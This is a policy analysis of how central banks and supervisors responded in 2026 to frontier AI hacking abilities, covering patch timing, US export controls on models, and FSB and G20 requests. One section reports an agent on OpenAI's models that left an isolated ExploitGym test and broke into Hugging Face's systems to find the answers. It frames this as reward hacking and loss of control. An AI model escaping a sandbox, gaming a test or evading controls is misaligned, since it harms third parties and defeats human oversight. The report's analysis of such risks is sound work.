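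In an invented example of how AI changes the choice, an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and five days of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%. Testing would save the bank an average of 1.5% × $10 million, or $150,000, but the flaw would stay open for those five days. If a successful attack would cost $50 million and has a 0.02% chance of happening each day, the delay would cost an average of 5 × 0.02% × $50 million, or $50,000. The bank should test the patch because testing saves more than the delay costs.

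If attackers with AI models are ten times as likely to succeed, the daily chance rises to 0.2% and the delay costs $500,000, so the bank should install the patch immediately. The two costs are equal at a daily chance of 0.06%. The chance may stay below that level for a system that outsiders cannot easily reach, in which case careful testing would still be the better choice.

Even when installing each patch quickly is the right choice, the outages can add up. A bank that tests and installs 10 such patches a month would expect 0.6 outages a year from them. If the number of patches tripled and the bank stopped testing, it would expect 7.2, or twelve times as many. In his letter to Parliament, Bailey similarly warned that a much higher volume of flaws could become a source of systemic risk even without any attacks, because banks and suppliers would have to make so many changes so quickly.

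A faulty patch is more dangerous when all banks install it at once. When banks update at different times, the first ones to have trouble can warn the others, but if supervisors persuade them all to update within hours, many may fail together, as CrowdStrike's customers did in July 2024. An individual bank has little reason to consider this risk when deciding how fast to update, so that responsibility falls to the authorities that oversee the whole financial system.

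### How regulators hope to reconcile the two

Buch wanted banks to have procedures for "rapid, risk-based remediation while maintaining operational stability", giving priority to emergency changes, critical fixes, systems exposed to the internet and the most important internal systems. In the example above, delay does the most harm in these cases. She also wanted banks to include such arrangements in their contracts with technology suppliers, and to check whether they had enough staff and tools for more frequent updates.

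Sorting flaws by urgency is sensible, but it becomes less useful as the number of urgent flaws grows. Organisations were already struggling to fix them before Mythos. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws CISA considered critical, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures cited by Crisanto and colleagues. The figures cover more than banks, which may do better than average, but they suggest that repair within hours is ambitious as a general standard. An FCA review of British firms found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond.

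Regulators also wanted banks to depend less on patches. A bank that has divided its network into separate parts, for example, has more time to test a patch. Buch suggested adding controls around old systems that banks cannot replace. Faster recovery also helps, because a bank that can restore a service in an hour can take more risk with a quick patch than one that needs three days.

Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, argued for faster patching outside the maintenance periods that banks normally schedule for nights or weekends. Regulators would then have to tolerate more planned downtime and treat it as a sign of responsible security rather than an operational failure.

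The institute's members would benefit from such leniency, but the argument has merit. A bank that expects criticism for every interruption has a reason to delay urgent repairs until the weekend, and customers can usually deal with a planned half-hour pause much more easily than an unexpected outage. Regulators would still have to stop banks from describing avoidable failures as planned maintenance. Neither Buch nor Bailey said in their July letters how much extra downtime they would accept, so banks had to balance the two demands without knowing how their supervisors would judge a mistake.

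### The December criticism

By early December, the authorities themselves faced pressure to move faster. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls on 3 December for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies.

The complaint about speed has some basis. Almost seven months passed between Anthropic's announcement and the ECB's deadline for action plans. At the pace AISI had estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have grown about 2.7 times in that period. The ECB then needed more time to study the plans and give its advice. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* warned that firms could not treat their response as a one-off exercise, because they also had to plan for future advances.

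In the ECB's defence, it had urged banks in May to act and did not tell them to wait for its feedback on their plans. Rough answers can cause harm if they lead to rushed changes in payment systems. They seem better suited to decisions a bank can easily reverse, such as temporarily disconnecting a little-used service from the internet. Supervisors could also say in advance how they will treat a short outage caused by an emergency patch. This would not require a long study, and banks would know sooner what to expect.

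The point about large technology companies is stronger. Buch told banks that they remained fully accountable for outsourced services, and wanted them to find out whether their suppliers were ready for faster patching. A very large bank may be able to insist on better terms, but a small one has little influence over a company with millions of customers and cannot fix most commercial software itself.

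Financial authorities have some direct influence over the suppliers they designate as critical. The EU already had a list of such suppliers, and in July 2026 Britain was preparing to bring four companies into its regime. Benjamin told MPs that the Bank's supervisors had entire divisions of specialists to oversee critical suppliers and that the four companies were open to discussion. Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's securities regulator, was less confident about European supervisors. She said in April that they needed to "up [their] game" to oversee such companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

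These regimes cover only some of the companies whose software banks use. Bailey acknowledged that other suppliers might be important to finance but not large enough to be designated, and proposed that banks manage them better. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which does not yet apply in full, is more relevant to the maker of an ordinary program that several hundred banks run on their own computers.

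## What do financial authorities now ask of AI developers and of the governments that control access?

In 2026 some financial authorities began asking for changes that bank supervisors have no power to order. Supervisors can press a bank to install patches faster, but they cannot make Anthropic share its best model with that bank or make OpenAI delay its next one. The authorities addressed most of their requests to governments, and the American government mattered most because it could decide which foreigners used the leading models.

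### Who could use Mythos?

Anthropic first shared Mythos with its launch partners and about 40 other organisations. On 29 May, Bailey complained that British banks still had no access, which contradicts an earlier press report that they had received the model. Bailey is probably the more reliable source, since the Bank of England supervises the largest British banks and he wanted them to have it. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

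He attributed the delay to the US administration's process but could not explain why it was "a bit different from one company to another", Milliken reported. British banks could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at short hacking tasks as the model that had caused the alarm, but they could not check their systems with that model.

One reason to share such a model slowly is that every new user adds an account that a thief could break into. But slow sharing leaves some banks in the same payment network less protected than others. An American bank that has fixed its own security flaws may still run short of money if a British bank that hasn't fixed its flaws is attacked and can't pay what it owes.

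### The June export directive

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company cut off foreign users' access to them. Seers reported for Reuters that the administration had at one point restricted Mythos to US nationals. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even inside the United States, so a restriction like this could also affect foreign staff at an American bank. The government lifted the controls on 1 July. Some of the foreign organisations that joined Anthropic's programme in early June may have lost access to the model within two weeks of getting it.

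The directive went further than the policy President Trump had announced. In May he postponed an executive order on voluntary contacts between developers and the government before a release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order he issued in June called for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. As the title suggests, Lawfare thought the government was licensing models in practice. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

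Foreign central banks had little way of predicting the next restriction. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information on the voluntary framework in early November.

### Why is dependence on foreign AI a financial risk?

APRA, the Australian bank supervisor, named the problem "sovereign access" risk 12 days after the directive. The ESRB also treated Europe's dependence on decisions made abroad as a danger. Its report, published on 7 July, still described access as suspended, although the US government had lifted the control six days earlier. The ESRB had adopted its formal warning on 25 June, so the description was probably correct when its staff wrote it.

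Nineteen days is long enough to matter to a bank that relies on one of these models to find flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 critical flaws reported each day. At that rate, researchers and companies would have reported about 380 in that time. Most would not be in the bank's own software, but its staff would have to work out which ones were.

A bank outside the US that buys from two AI companies could still lose both services at once if both companies are American. Suppose, for illustration, that each service has a 2% chance of failing in a given month, independently of the other. The chance that both fail is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. If there is also a 1% chance that the US government cuts off foreign users of both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.04%, or 26 times as high. A cutoff would also affect every other bank in the country that uses these services at the same time.

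Restrictions are also likely to come at a bad time for banks, because governments have most reason to restrict a model that is unusually good at hacking, and banks most want such a model for defence. The restrictions do not affect criminals who use a stolen copy or a downloaded open-weight model.

A bank can keep an open-weight model as a backup, since nobody can withdraw a model that already runs on the bank's own machines. The backup would be some months behind the leading closed models, and the bank would have to pay for the hardware and people to run it. That seems reasonable for a large bank. An agreement between governments that guaranteed continued access would be much more useful to a small bank, but the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to act quickly.

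Bailey made this argument more broadly in his August letter to the G20. Vasques quotes him as writing that differences between countries in their laws and cyber abilities "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". A wider disruption can begin in a country whose banks cannot get the best defensive tools.

### Testing before release

In May Bailey was asking for access, and by July he was also asking governments to examine models before companies sold them widely. In his reply to the Daily Mail on 23 July, he wrote that the Bank of England had called for stronger international coordination around "testing frontier AI models before wider deployment", and pointed out that no country could isolate itself from the risks.

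He did not describe a procedure there, but the main steps are fairly clear from what AISI already does. A developer would give an unreleased model to government testers, who would measure how well it attacks simulated networks. The testers would tell other countries' authorities what to expect, and the developer would strengthen its safeguards or delay the release if the results were bad. Meanwhile, software makers would repair any flaws the model had found.

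The 30 days in the American order would probably be enough time to test a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours, so testers could repeat it many times in a month. It would not be enough time to fix the software flaws, because software makers usually get 90 days to write a fix and banks then have to install it. A month's warning would let banks add staff and disconnect exposed systems, but many of the flaws would still be unpatched when the model is released.

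Coordination matters because a delay by one company or country gains little time if others carry on. Testing also cannot undo the spread of an open-weight model or stop a developer in a country that does not take part.

### The August letter

Bailey's request to the G20 was more general. He wanted governments around the world to help make sure that developers release their models safely, which he said "should in my view be a priority". Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* quotes his explanation that many countries had no procedures for controlling how companies develop and release the most advanced models. Recent events had made this clear to him. These presumably included the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test, although Fitzgerald noted that Bailey did not directly address it.

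The request was unusual for the chair of a body that deals with banks and markets. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interpreted it as an effort to move safety controls "further upstream", from the banks that face a model's risks to the developers that release it. On this reading, authorities would ensure that developers had adequate testing and security before a powerful model became widely available.

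That interpretation is plausible and fits Bailey's July letter, but the Financial Stability Board's press release used looser wording. It called only for "appropriate steps" without defining them, so a government could claim to have taken them by asking developers a few questions. The words "in my view" also suggest that Bailey was giving his own opinion, and that the FSB's members may not have agreed on a common demand.

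The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors did not take up the request when they met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. In the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), they welcomed investment in AI and said it was important to address its risks, including those to the financial sector. They wanted to use AI to strengthen cyber resilience and looked forward to the FSB's advice on how financial firms should adopt it. The statement contains nothing about releasing models or testing them before release.

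The United States held the G20 presidency, so the government that controlled access to Mythos also set the agenda. It had made growth and private-sector innovation priorities, and the ministers promised in their statement to reduce burdensome regulation. International testing rules would have been an awkward fit. But there is no sign that the AI passages caused an open dispute. All members present agreed to the statement except China, which objected to four paragraphs on other subjects.

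### From a kill switch to the 2027 agenda

Bailey continued to raise the issue in the UK. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported on 30 September that he wanted a way to shut AI down to be available before formal rules were in place. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought technology was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more interconnected.

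A kill switch is most useful for a model that runs on its developer's servers, or for an AI agent that a bank uses. It would not help against a criminal running a downloaded model.

His next letter to the G20, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), written on 12 October ahead of a meeting in Bangkok, was more routine. The FSB's summary, which Basar reproduced, calls for continued vigilance but contains no request about model release. Bailey was mainly introducing reports that the US presidency had asked the FSB to write, so the omission should not be read as a retreat.

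The FSB's members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. They judged that advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system and agreed to keep monitoring them, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They also worried that companies borrowing heavily to invest in AI might struggle to repay if those investments earned less than expected.

AI will be one of the FSB's priorities for 2027, along with global stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), non-bank financial firms, and cheaper and faster cross-border payments. The FSB plans to publish the full programme early that year. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, so Bailey's ideas may be received more favourably than they were in Asheville.

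### What work has the FSB begun?

The FSB has finished its advice on adopting AI, but it planned that work before anyone outside Anthropic was worried about Mythos. According to JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme*, the advice was already among the year's tasks in the programme the FSB published in February. The FSB consulted on a draft in June and published the final 12 practices on 15 October. They cover matters such as the board's responsibilities, human oversight, preparing for cyber attacks and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers.

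The August letter led to work that was less complete. The Record reported that the FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. In November, FSB members discussed further work on operational resilience and on AI in fraud, and considered whether to update the FSB's earlier publications.

| Subject | Status by early December 2026 | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
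| Responsible adoption of AI | Final report published in October | Financial firms |
| Using frontier models for defence | FSB examining it since at least August | Financial firms |
| Operational resilience and AI in fraud | Members discussed further work in November | Not yet settled |
| Updating earlier FSB publications | Members discussed it in November | The FSB |
| Safe release and deployment of models | Request in Bailey's August letter | Governments and developers |

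Only the last subject is mainly about developers, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has shown the least work on it. The FSB's *Financial Innovation* page lists its recent publications in this field, including the sound practices, a summary of the consultation responses and papers on stablecoins, but no report on releasing or testing frontier models. The 2027 programme could change this, but so far the FSB has asked others to deal with model release while it works on how banks use AI and recover from attacks.

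### Should financial authorities have a say?

The best argument for giving financial authorities a say in the release of AI models is that they have to deal with the damage. If an attack stops payments, a central bank has to restart them and lend to banks that run short of cash, even if it had no say in releasing the model the attackers used. The worst case could be very expensive. The Record described a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite data throughout the financial system and restoring it takes years.

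Central banks have also long dealt with a problem that is fairly new to AI companies. A bank can make a loan that is sensible for itself but adds to a danger it shares with other banks. Similarly, a developer can release a model that is profitable and reasonably safe for most users but leaves hospitals and banks to pay for thousands of urgent repairs. On 29 June, while the US directive was still in force, Breeden (2026) argued in the speech *Agents of change* that central bankers had to make sure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability".

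The FSB could also pass on a warning about a new model to the authorities of its 24 member countries and jurisdictions, and to those of about 70 others it meets regularly. Many of those 70 are unlikely to have a testing body like AISI.

Sceptics have good reasons to want financial authorities to stay out of release decisions. Few bank supervisors can judge whether a model's safeguards will hold, and their warnings relied heavily on AISI and the labs. In August the FSB promised only to consider steps "within its mandate and expertise". It cannot give orders even to banks, and its members mostly have no legal power over AI developers. A central bank is also likely to care more about payment systems than about the hospitals or small companies that a delayed model might help. Governments made central banks independent for a limited set of tasks, and deciding which technologies the public may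 use is a much more political task.

These objections apply more strongly to giving financial authorities a veto than to letting them advise. A central bank can explain how long banks need to install patches, or what would happen if a particular payment system stopped for two days, without understanding how a model works. It could also help design better tests. AISI's best-known ranges simulate a corporate network, an industrial control system and a research company, but not a payment system, which the Bank of England understands better than AISI does.

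### Treating AI companies as critical suppliers

Designating AI companies as critical third parties would give financial regulators some formal power over them, and Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted Britain to do this. The finance ministry decides which suppliers to designate, and regulators can then set standards for the services those suppliers sell to financial firms, demand information and investigate failures. The EU has a similar regime under DORA, but left Anthropic and OpenAI off its first list of critical suppliers.

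Designating an AI developer would help if many banks came to rely on its model for important work. Regulators could find out how the developer would restore the service after a failure, and whether banks could switch to another model. In March, however, the Bank of England saw little sign of such dependence. The case for designation will become stronger as banks start to depend on these models, including for finding flaws in their own software.

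Designation would do little about the two main problems of 2026, criminals using AI models and customers losing access to them. It is meant to keep a supplier's service reliable, and a British or European designation could not override an American export control. Regulators could require a plan for losing access, but the developer would still have to obey its own government.

### Copying macroprudential supervision

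A more ambitious proposal is to supervise frontier AI the way authorities supervise the financial system as a whole. Supervisors would examine all the leading developers together, as well as checking whether each new model was safe by itself. They might find, for example, that several developers relied on similar safeguards, so one trick would get past all of them.

An AI supervisor could copy several tools from bank supervision. The FSB publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, which must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. National authorities can also raise capital requirements for all banks when lending is growing dangerously fast. An AI supervisor could identify the developers whose models could do the most harm, and ask for more monitoring or slower releases when abilities were improving quickly. Such requirements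 would make development more expensive, as OpenAI's extra monitoring did in August.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. If the authorities raise the capital requirement by one percentage point, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another $1 billion of capital. No measure of a model's danger is as settled. Within three months, AISI had to sharply revise its estimate of the pace of progress, and Mythos then did too well on the longest tasks for AISI to measure the model's limits. A supervisor who tied strict rules to such figures would often have to change the rules.

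Bank capital also protects people in a way that has no close equivalent in AI. It makes a bank's shareholders absorb losses on bad loans before its depositors do. But when someone uses an AI model to attack a bank, most of the loss falls on the bank and its customers, unless the law makes the developer pay.

Foreign AI developers would also be hard to supervise. A big international bank has a supervisor in its home country, which shares information with supervisors in the other countries where the bank operates. Those supervisors can also act against the bank's local branch or subsidiary. An AI developer may serve a country over the internet without having much of a business there, so its home government matters more. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is the US government. Unless it agreed to share control, other countries could do little more than ask for test results or restrict sales in their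 own markets.

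## What changed in the meaning of AI risk as it passed between communities?

AI labs, security specialists, bank supervisors and central banks all warned about frontier models in 2026, but each community had its own risk frame, meaning its account of what the danger is, who causes it, who suffers and who should act. Some of the labs' concerns were lost by the time the warnings reached the G20, most importantly the possibility that a model might act against its operators' wishes. Central banks added worries about markets and debt.

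### Four views of one flaw

Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in a file-exchange program that several hundred banks use. The staff of an AI lab would worry mostly about the model, because if it can find this flaw it can find others, and its successor will probably be better at it. They would test the model before releasing it and search their records for signs of what customers had tried. They would consider harm both from people misusing the model and from the model acting on its own. After one of its tests went wrong in July, OpenAI warned that AI agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in The National, 2026). The labs plan for harms much larger than one bank's losses, such as the mass deaths in OpenAI's framework. They expect developers to act first, backed by governments.

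Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. This doesn't show which company worries more, since Anthropic may have published more text.

A security researcher would care more about the software flaw than about the AI model, and would want to know whether others can reproduce the flaw, whether an outsider can reach it and whether anyone is already exploiting it. The attacker is a criminal or a hostile state that uses AI to save time. Crisanto and colleagues quote an assessment by Britain's NCSC that skilled work such as writing exploit code "can increasingly be automated using AI in certain circumstances". The qualifier "in certain circumstances" is typical of a profession that judges an attack by whether it works on a particular target. The victims could be hospitals or shops as well as banks. Software makers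 and their users have to act, within hours if attackers already know about the flaw.

A bank supervisor would see several hundred banks that all have to fix the same flaw. The supervisor would ask when each bank learned of the flaw, how long it took to install the patch, and whether it could have kept making payments after a break-in. The attacker's identity would hardly matter. Crisanto and colleagues, who write for supervisors, trace the risk to shorter times for fixing flaws, a higher likelihood of break-ins and greater dependence on suppliers. A supervisor can examine all of this at a bank and hold its board responsible.

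A central bank would worry about how many banks are affected, because one program could interrupt payments across a whole country. The Bank of England wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption". Central banks have less direct evidence, since no cyber attack has yet caused a financial crisis, so they rely on scenarios, market data and other people's tests of the models. They also look further ahead than supervisors do and have to ask governments for help. Lagarde asked for the most. *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that she wanted rules for AI modelled on the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

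| | AI labs and safety researchers | Security professionals | Bank supervisors | Central banks and international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Models with dangerous abilities | Flaws that attackers use before anyone fixes them | A bank that cannot patch or recover in time | Trouble that spreads through the financial system |
| Who causes it | People who misuse a model, or the model itself | Criminals and hostile states | Attackers, helped by a bank's weak controls | Attackers, shared suppliers and markets that move together |
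| Who suffers | The public, on a very large scale | Anyone who runs the software | The bank and its customers | The economy |
| Evidence | Tests of models and customer records | Working exploits and known break-ins | Inspections, incident reports and recovery tests | Scenarios, market data and borrowed test results |
| Period | Before the next release | Hours to months | Days for patches, months for plans | Months to years |
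| Who should act | Developers, then governments | Software makers and their users | Banks' boards | Governments, regulators and developers |

### What the financial texts left out

OpenAI's framework lists hacking alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy covers similar dangers but has no threshold for hacking. Both companies planned for harm by people and by the models themselves.

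Little of this reached the financial texts of the spring. Leaving out biological weapons is easy to defend, since a bank supervisor can do nothing about them. Loss of control is closer to a supervisor's work, but Bailey's remarks in April, Britain's joint statement in May and the FSB's account of its June meeting focused on attackers and the repairs needed to stop them. In all three of the ESRB's scenarios, people rather than AI systems decide to attack.

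The Bank of England's July report described much the same contest between attackers and defenders. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) quoted the report's description of models as "increasingly capable of identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The Bank could not tell which side better AI would help more, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

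The exceptions came mostly from central banks' work on the AI that financial firms use themselves. In late June, Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything an agent did. teiss took this as her first signal that AI might need its own rules. The Bank of England was also researching kill switches for AI trading agents, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

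Bailey told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that the cyber threat from frontier AI and banks' own use of AI were both important but "need to be kept separate". While discussing banks' use of AI, he said that models "learn to cheat and they learn to lie", which the Bank had heard from the companies that develop them. He thought trading by AI agents was still "more talk than actuality".

Central bankers knew about loss of control by early summer. They saw it as a problem for banks that might one day adopt AI agents, and they saw hacking, the urgent problem, as something people do. The Hugging Face incident fitted neither category, because no bank had adopted the agent and no attacker was directing it.

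### When a test reached a real company

In July an agent running on OpenAI's models was taking a test based on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing problems, in an environment meant to be isolated. It went looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. It left the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and entered its systems. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and credentials, and no changes to anything the public uses. The company had used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

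OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards, supplied a lot of computing power and let the agent act by itself, so the test was a poor guide to what a public product would do. But models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, concluded that the agent had pursued a narrow task in a harmful way, and that this did not show that models could develop malicious aims. They still took the incident seriously because a legitimate goal had led to actions "beyond effective human oversight". They advised financial firms to assess the whole system around a model, including its permissions and its access to other systems, because a model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

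Many safety researchers could accept that description but find it less reassuring, because they have argued for years that an AI system can do great harm without malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would try to break into other machines and acquire resources, because these would help it reach its goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discusses "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Looking up the answers to a test is a simple example.

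The absence of a malicious aim matters a lot to a security agency, which has to work out who is behind an attack and what they will do next. It is less comforting to people who worry about loss of control, because it means an ordinary instruction was enough.

OpenAI found the incident more alarming than the institute did. In late August it called it a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now get around technical controls and "collaborate through unapproved channels", The National reported, whereas Crisanto and colleagues had described a single agent. The two also emphasised different remedies. OpenAI wanted sustained investment in control and in alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. That is mainly work for developers, but a bank can limit an agent's permissions itself.

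OpenAI removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment fully, so the incident was partly an ordinary security lapse. Better isolation might well have prevented it, and one incident under such unusual conditions is little evidence of how often others will happen. But whoever builds an isolated environment has to find every gap before the model does, and OpenAI was testing these models because they were good at finding gaps.

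### Did loss of control enter the financial texts?

The meaning of AI risk changed slowly and in only a few places. Bailey's August letter to the G20 did not directly address the incident. The clearest change came in the Bank of England's November report, which cites recent incidents as evidence of "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The Bank used "aligning", a term from safety research, in a passage about cyber and operational risk, joining two subjects that Bailey had wanted to keep separate in July.

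Other central bankers still talked mainly about attackers. In November, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance and described the attackers as anonymous and hard to trace, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, worried that a bank might be unable to confirm whether an AI agent acting in a customer's account had the customer's permission, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The bank would see the same payment request whether the agent belonged to a thief or was the customer's own agent exceeding its instructions.

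Officials and economists also turned loss of control into questions already familiar to banks, such as who would be liable. Bailey said that, as he understood the law, a human agent who goes beyond their instructions is liable for the result. An AI agent is not a legal person, so he thought the bank using it would probably be liable, though he stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the issue had hardly come up in practice. If he is right, banks have a strong reason to restrict their AI agents.

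Nagaraj and Lee adapted the formula banks use to estimate expected losses on loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the money the bank would then lose and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can affect. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of doing something harmful, the damage would be $50,000 per system and the agent can reach 400 systems. The expected harm is 0.1% × $50,000 × 400, or $20,000 a year. Limiting the agent to 40 systems reduces the expected harm to $2,000 a year, whether a criminal or the agent itself would cause it.

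Nagaraj and Lee were more concerned about irreversible harm. They argue that monitoring cannot prevent it, so firms have to remove in advance an agent's ability to cause it and avoid depending too much on any single model. Their argument assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption seems too strong for a bank that makes a person approve every large payment, provided the person really checks. It is more convincing for a kill switch, because somebody has to notice the trouble before using it.

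### Worries that did not come from the labs

Central banks had studied herding by trading software before 2026, and more capable agents gave them further reasons to worry. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall also saw a threat to liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell. For example, two agents that quote prices might collude without being told to, if each learns that it earns more by keeping a wide gap between its buying and selling prices as long as the other does the same.

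Later in November the committee looked beyond trading to payments and investment services, and considered what would happen if agents at different firms reacted to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Such herding causes harm because the agents all act the same way, even though each may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so herding is neither misuse nor loss of control. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year entirely about AI, Barr warned that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets.

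Some of these fears may be premature. AI agents that moved their owners' savings to whichever bank looked best could speed up a bank run if millions of people used them. But Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such runs unlikely.

The financing of AI was a more immediate concern. In July, Stephen Blyth, another member of the committee, told MPs that AI companies were increasingly paying for their expansion with debt, and that hedge funds and ordinary investors were betting on AI shares with borrowed money. An MP cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a reasonable return. Blyth did not think this was impossible, but he thought share prices depended on quite an optimistic path for future earnings. Bailey added that investors had priced every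 company as if it would win, and that this never happens.

Borrowing makes a fall in prices more dangerous. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of AI shares. If the shares fall by 20% to $240 million, the fund has only $40 million left after subtracting its debt. To get back to its original ratio of $3 of shares for each $1 of its own money, it has to sell half of its remaining shares, leaving $120 million. Other funds in the same position would be selling too, which would push prices down further.

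By November the Bank of England considered the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The ECB warned that circular financing made real demand hard to judge. It thought a fall in AI shares would do little direct damage to euro area banks, but they could lose money through their links to investment funds and other financial firms. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said households were also exposed because the funds that hold their savings had bought more AI shares and debt (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026).

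"AI risk" had become a broad term. Reuters reported that 87% of people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They mentioned cyber attacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits, so the figure does not show how many feared hacking. *AI may be going too far, too fast* (Central Banking, 20 November 2026) reported that Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, saw multiple risks to financial stability in AI's rapid advance. Her concern about speed resembled that of the labs, which had worried since at least April that AI's abilities were growing faster than defences.

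The labs feared that models would become very capable very soon, whereas the worry about share prices was partly the opposite, that investors would lose money if AI earned less than they expected. Both could still happen together. Bailey said in November that AI investment might threaten financial stability if public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), and a serious incident with an AI agent could weaken that trust.

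### Did narrowing the concern help?

Banks could act on the narrower concern more easily. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the ECB asked 110 banks for plans to patch faster and recover sooner. A request to prepare for AI systems escaping human control would have been much harder to answer. Many of the measures also work whatever the cause of a break-in. For example, dividing a network into separate parts slows down an AI agent that has escaped human control as well as a criminal.

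People who picture a human attacker assume a human motive, so they ask who would want to attack a bank and what might deter them. Fear of retaliation may hold back a state's hackers, but it might not restrain an AI agent. The agent that entered Hugging Face did so because the company seemed likely to have something useful, not because of any grievance.

The narrow version of AI risk, which covers only attackers using AI, also makes the authorities' encouragement of banks to defend themselves with AI look safer than it is. A defensive agent may need to read a bank's code, search its network and perhaps install patches, which requires wide access to the systems the bank most wants to protect. If loss of control is also a danger, the bank is accepting more of that risk to reduce the risk from attackers, and it should limit the agent's permissions from the start.

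Narrowing the concern to criminals was therefore a sensible way to get banks to repair their systems in the spring, but a worse basis for deciding what to ask of AI developers. An official with this narrower concern may be satisfied when a developer restricts its models to verified users. That restriction doesn't cover cases like OpenAI's July test, in which OpenAI itself was the only user.

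## Why did this concern spread when it did, and by this route?

Well before 2026, central banks had most of what they needed to see the danger. They had spent about ten years studying how a cyber attack might spread, and in November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent had found an unknown flaw in widely used software. Yet the subject reached the top of their agenda only in April 2026, within about a week. Five of social scientists' theories about how ideas and policies spread fit some part of this story. But a flexible theory can fit almost anything afterwards, so it helps to look also at similar news that finance largely ignored.

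### Five theories of how ideas travel

The political scientist Peter Haas emphasised the role of experts. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on "epistemic communities", describes them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they do not understand, and the network gains influence as its members take posts in government. On this theory, the central banks with the closest ties to AI testers should have reacted first, and officials should have adopted the testers' view of the danger along with their figures.

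John Kingdon's 1984 book on American policymaking gives chance a larger role. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his idea that problems, political will and solutions develop in three separate "streams", and that policy changes when they meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Solutions take years to develop, so their supporters often prepare them in advance and wait for a suitable problem.

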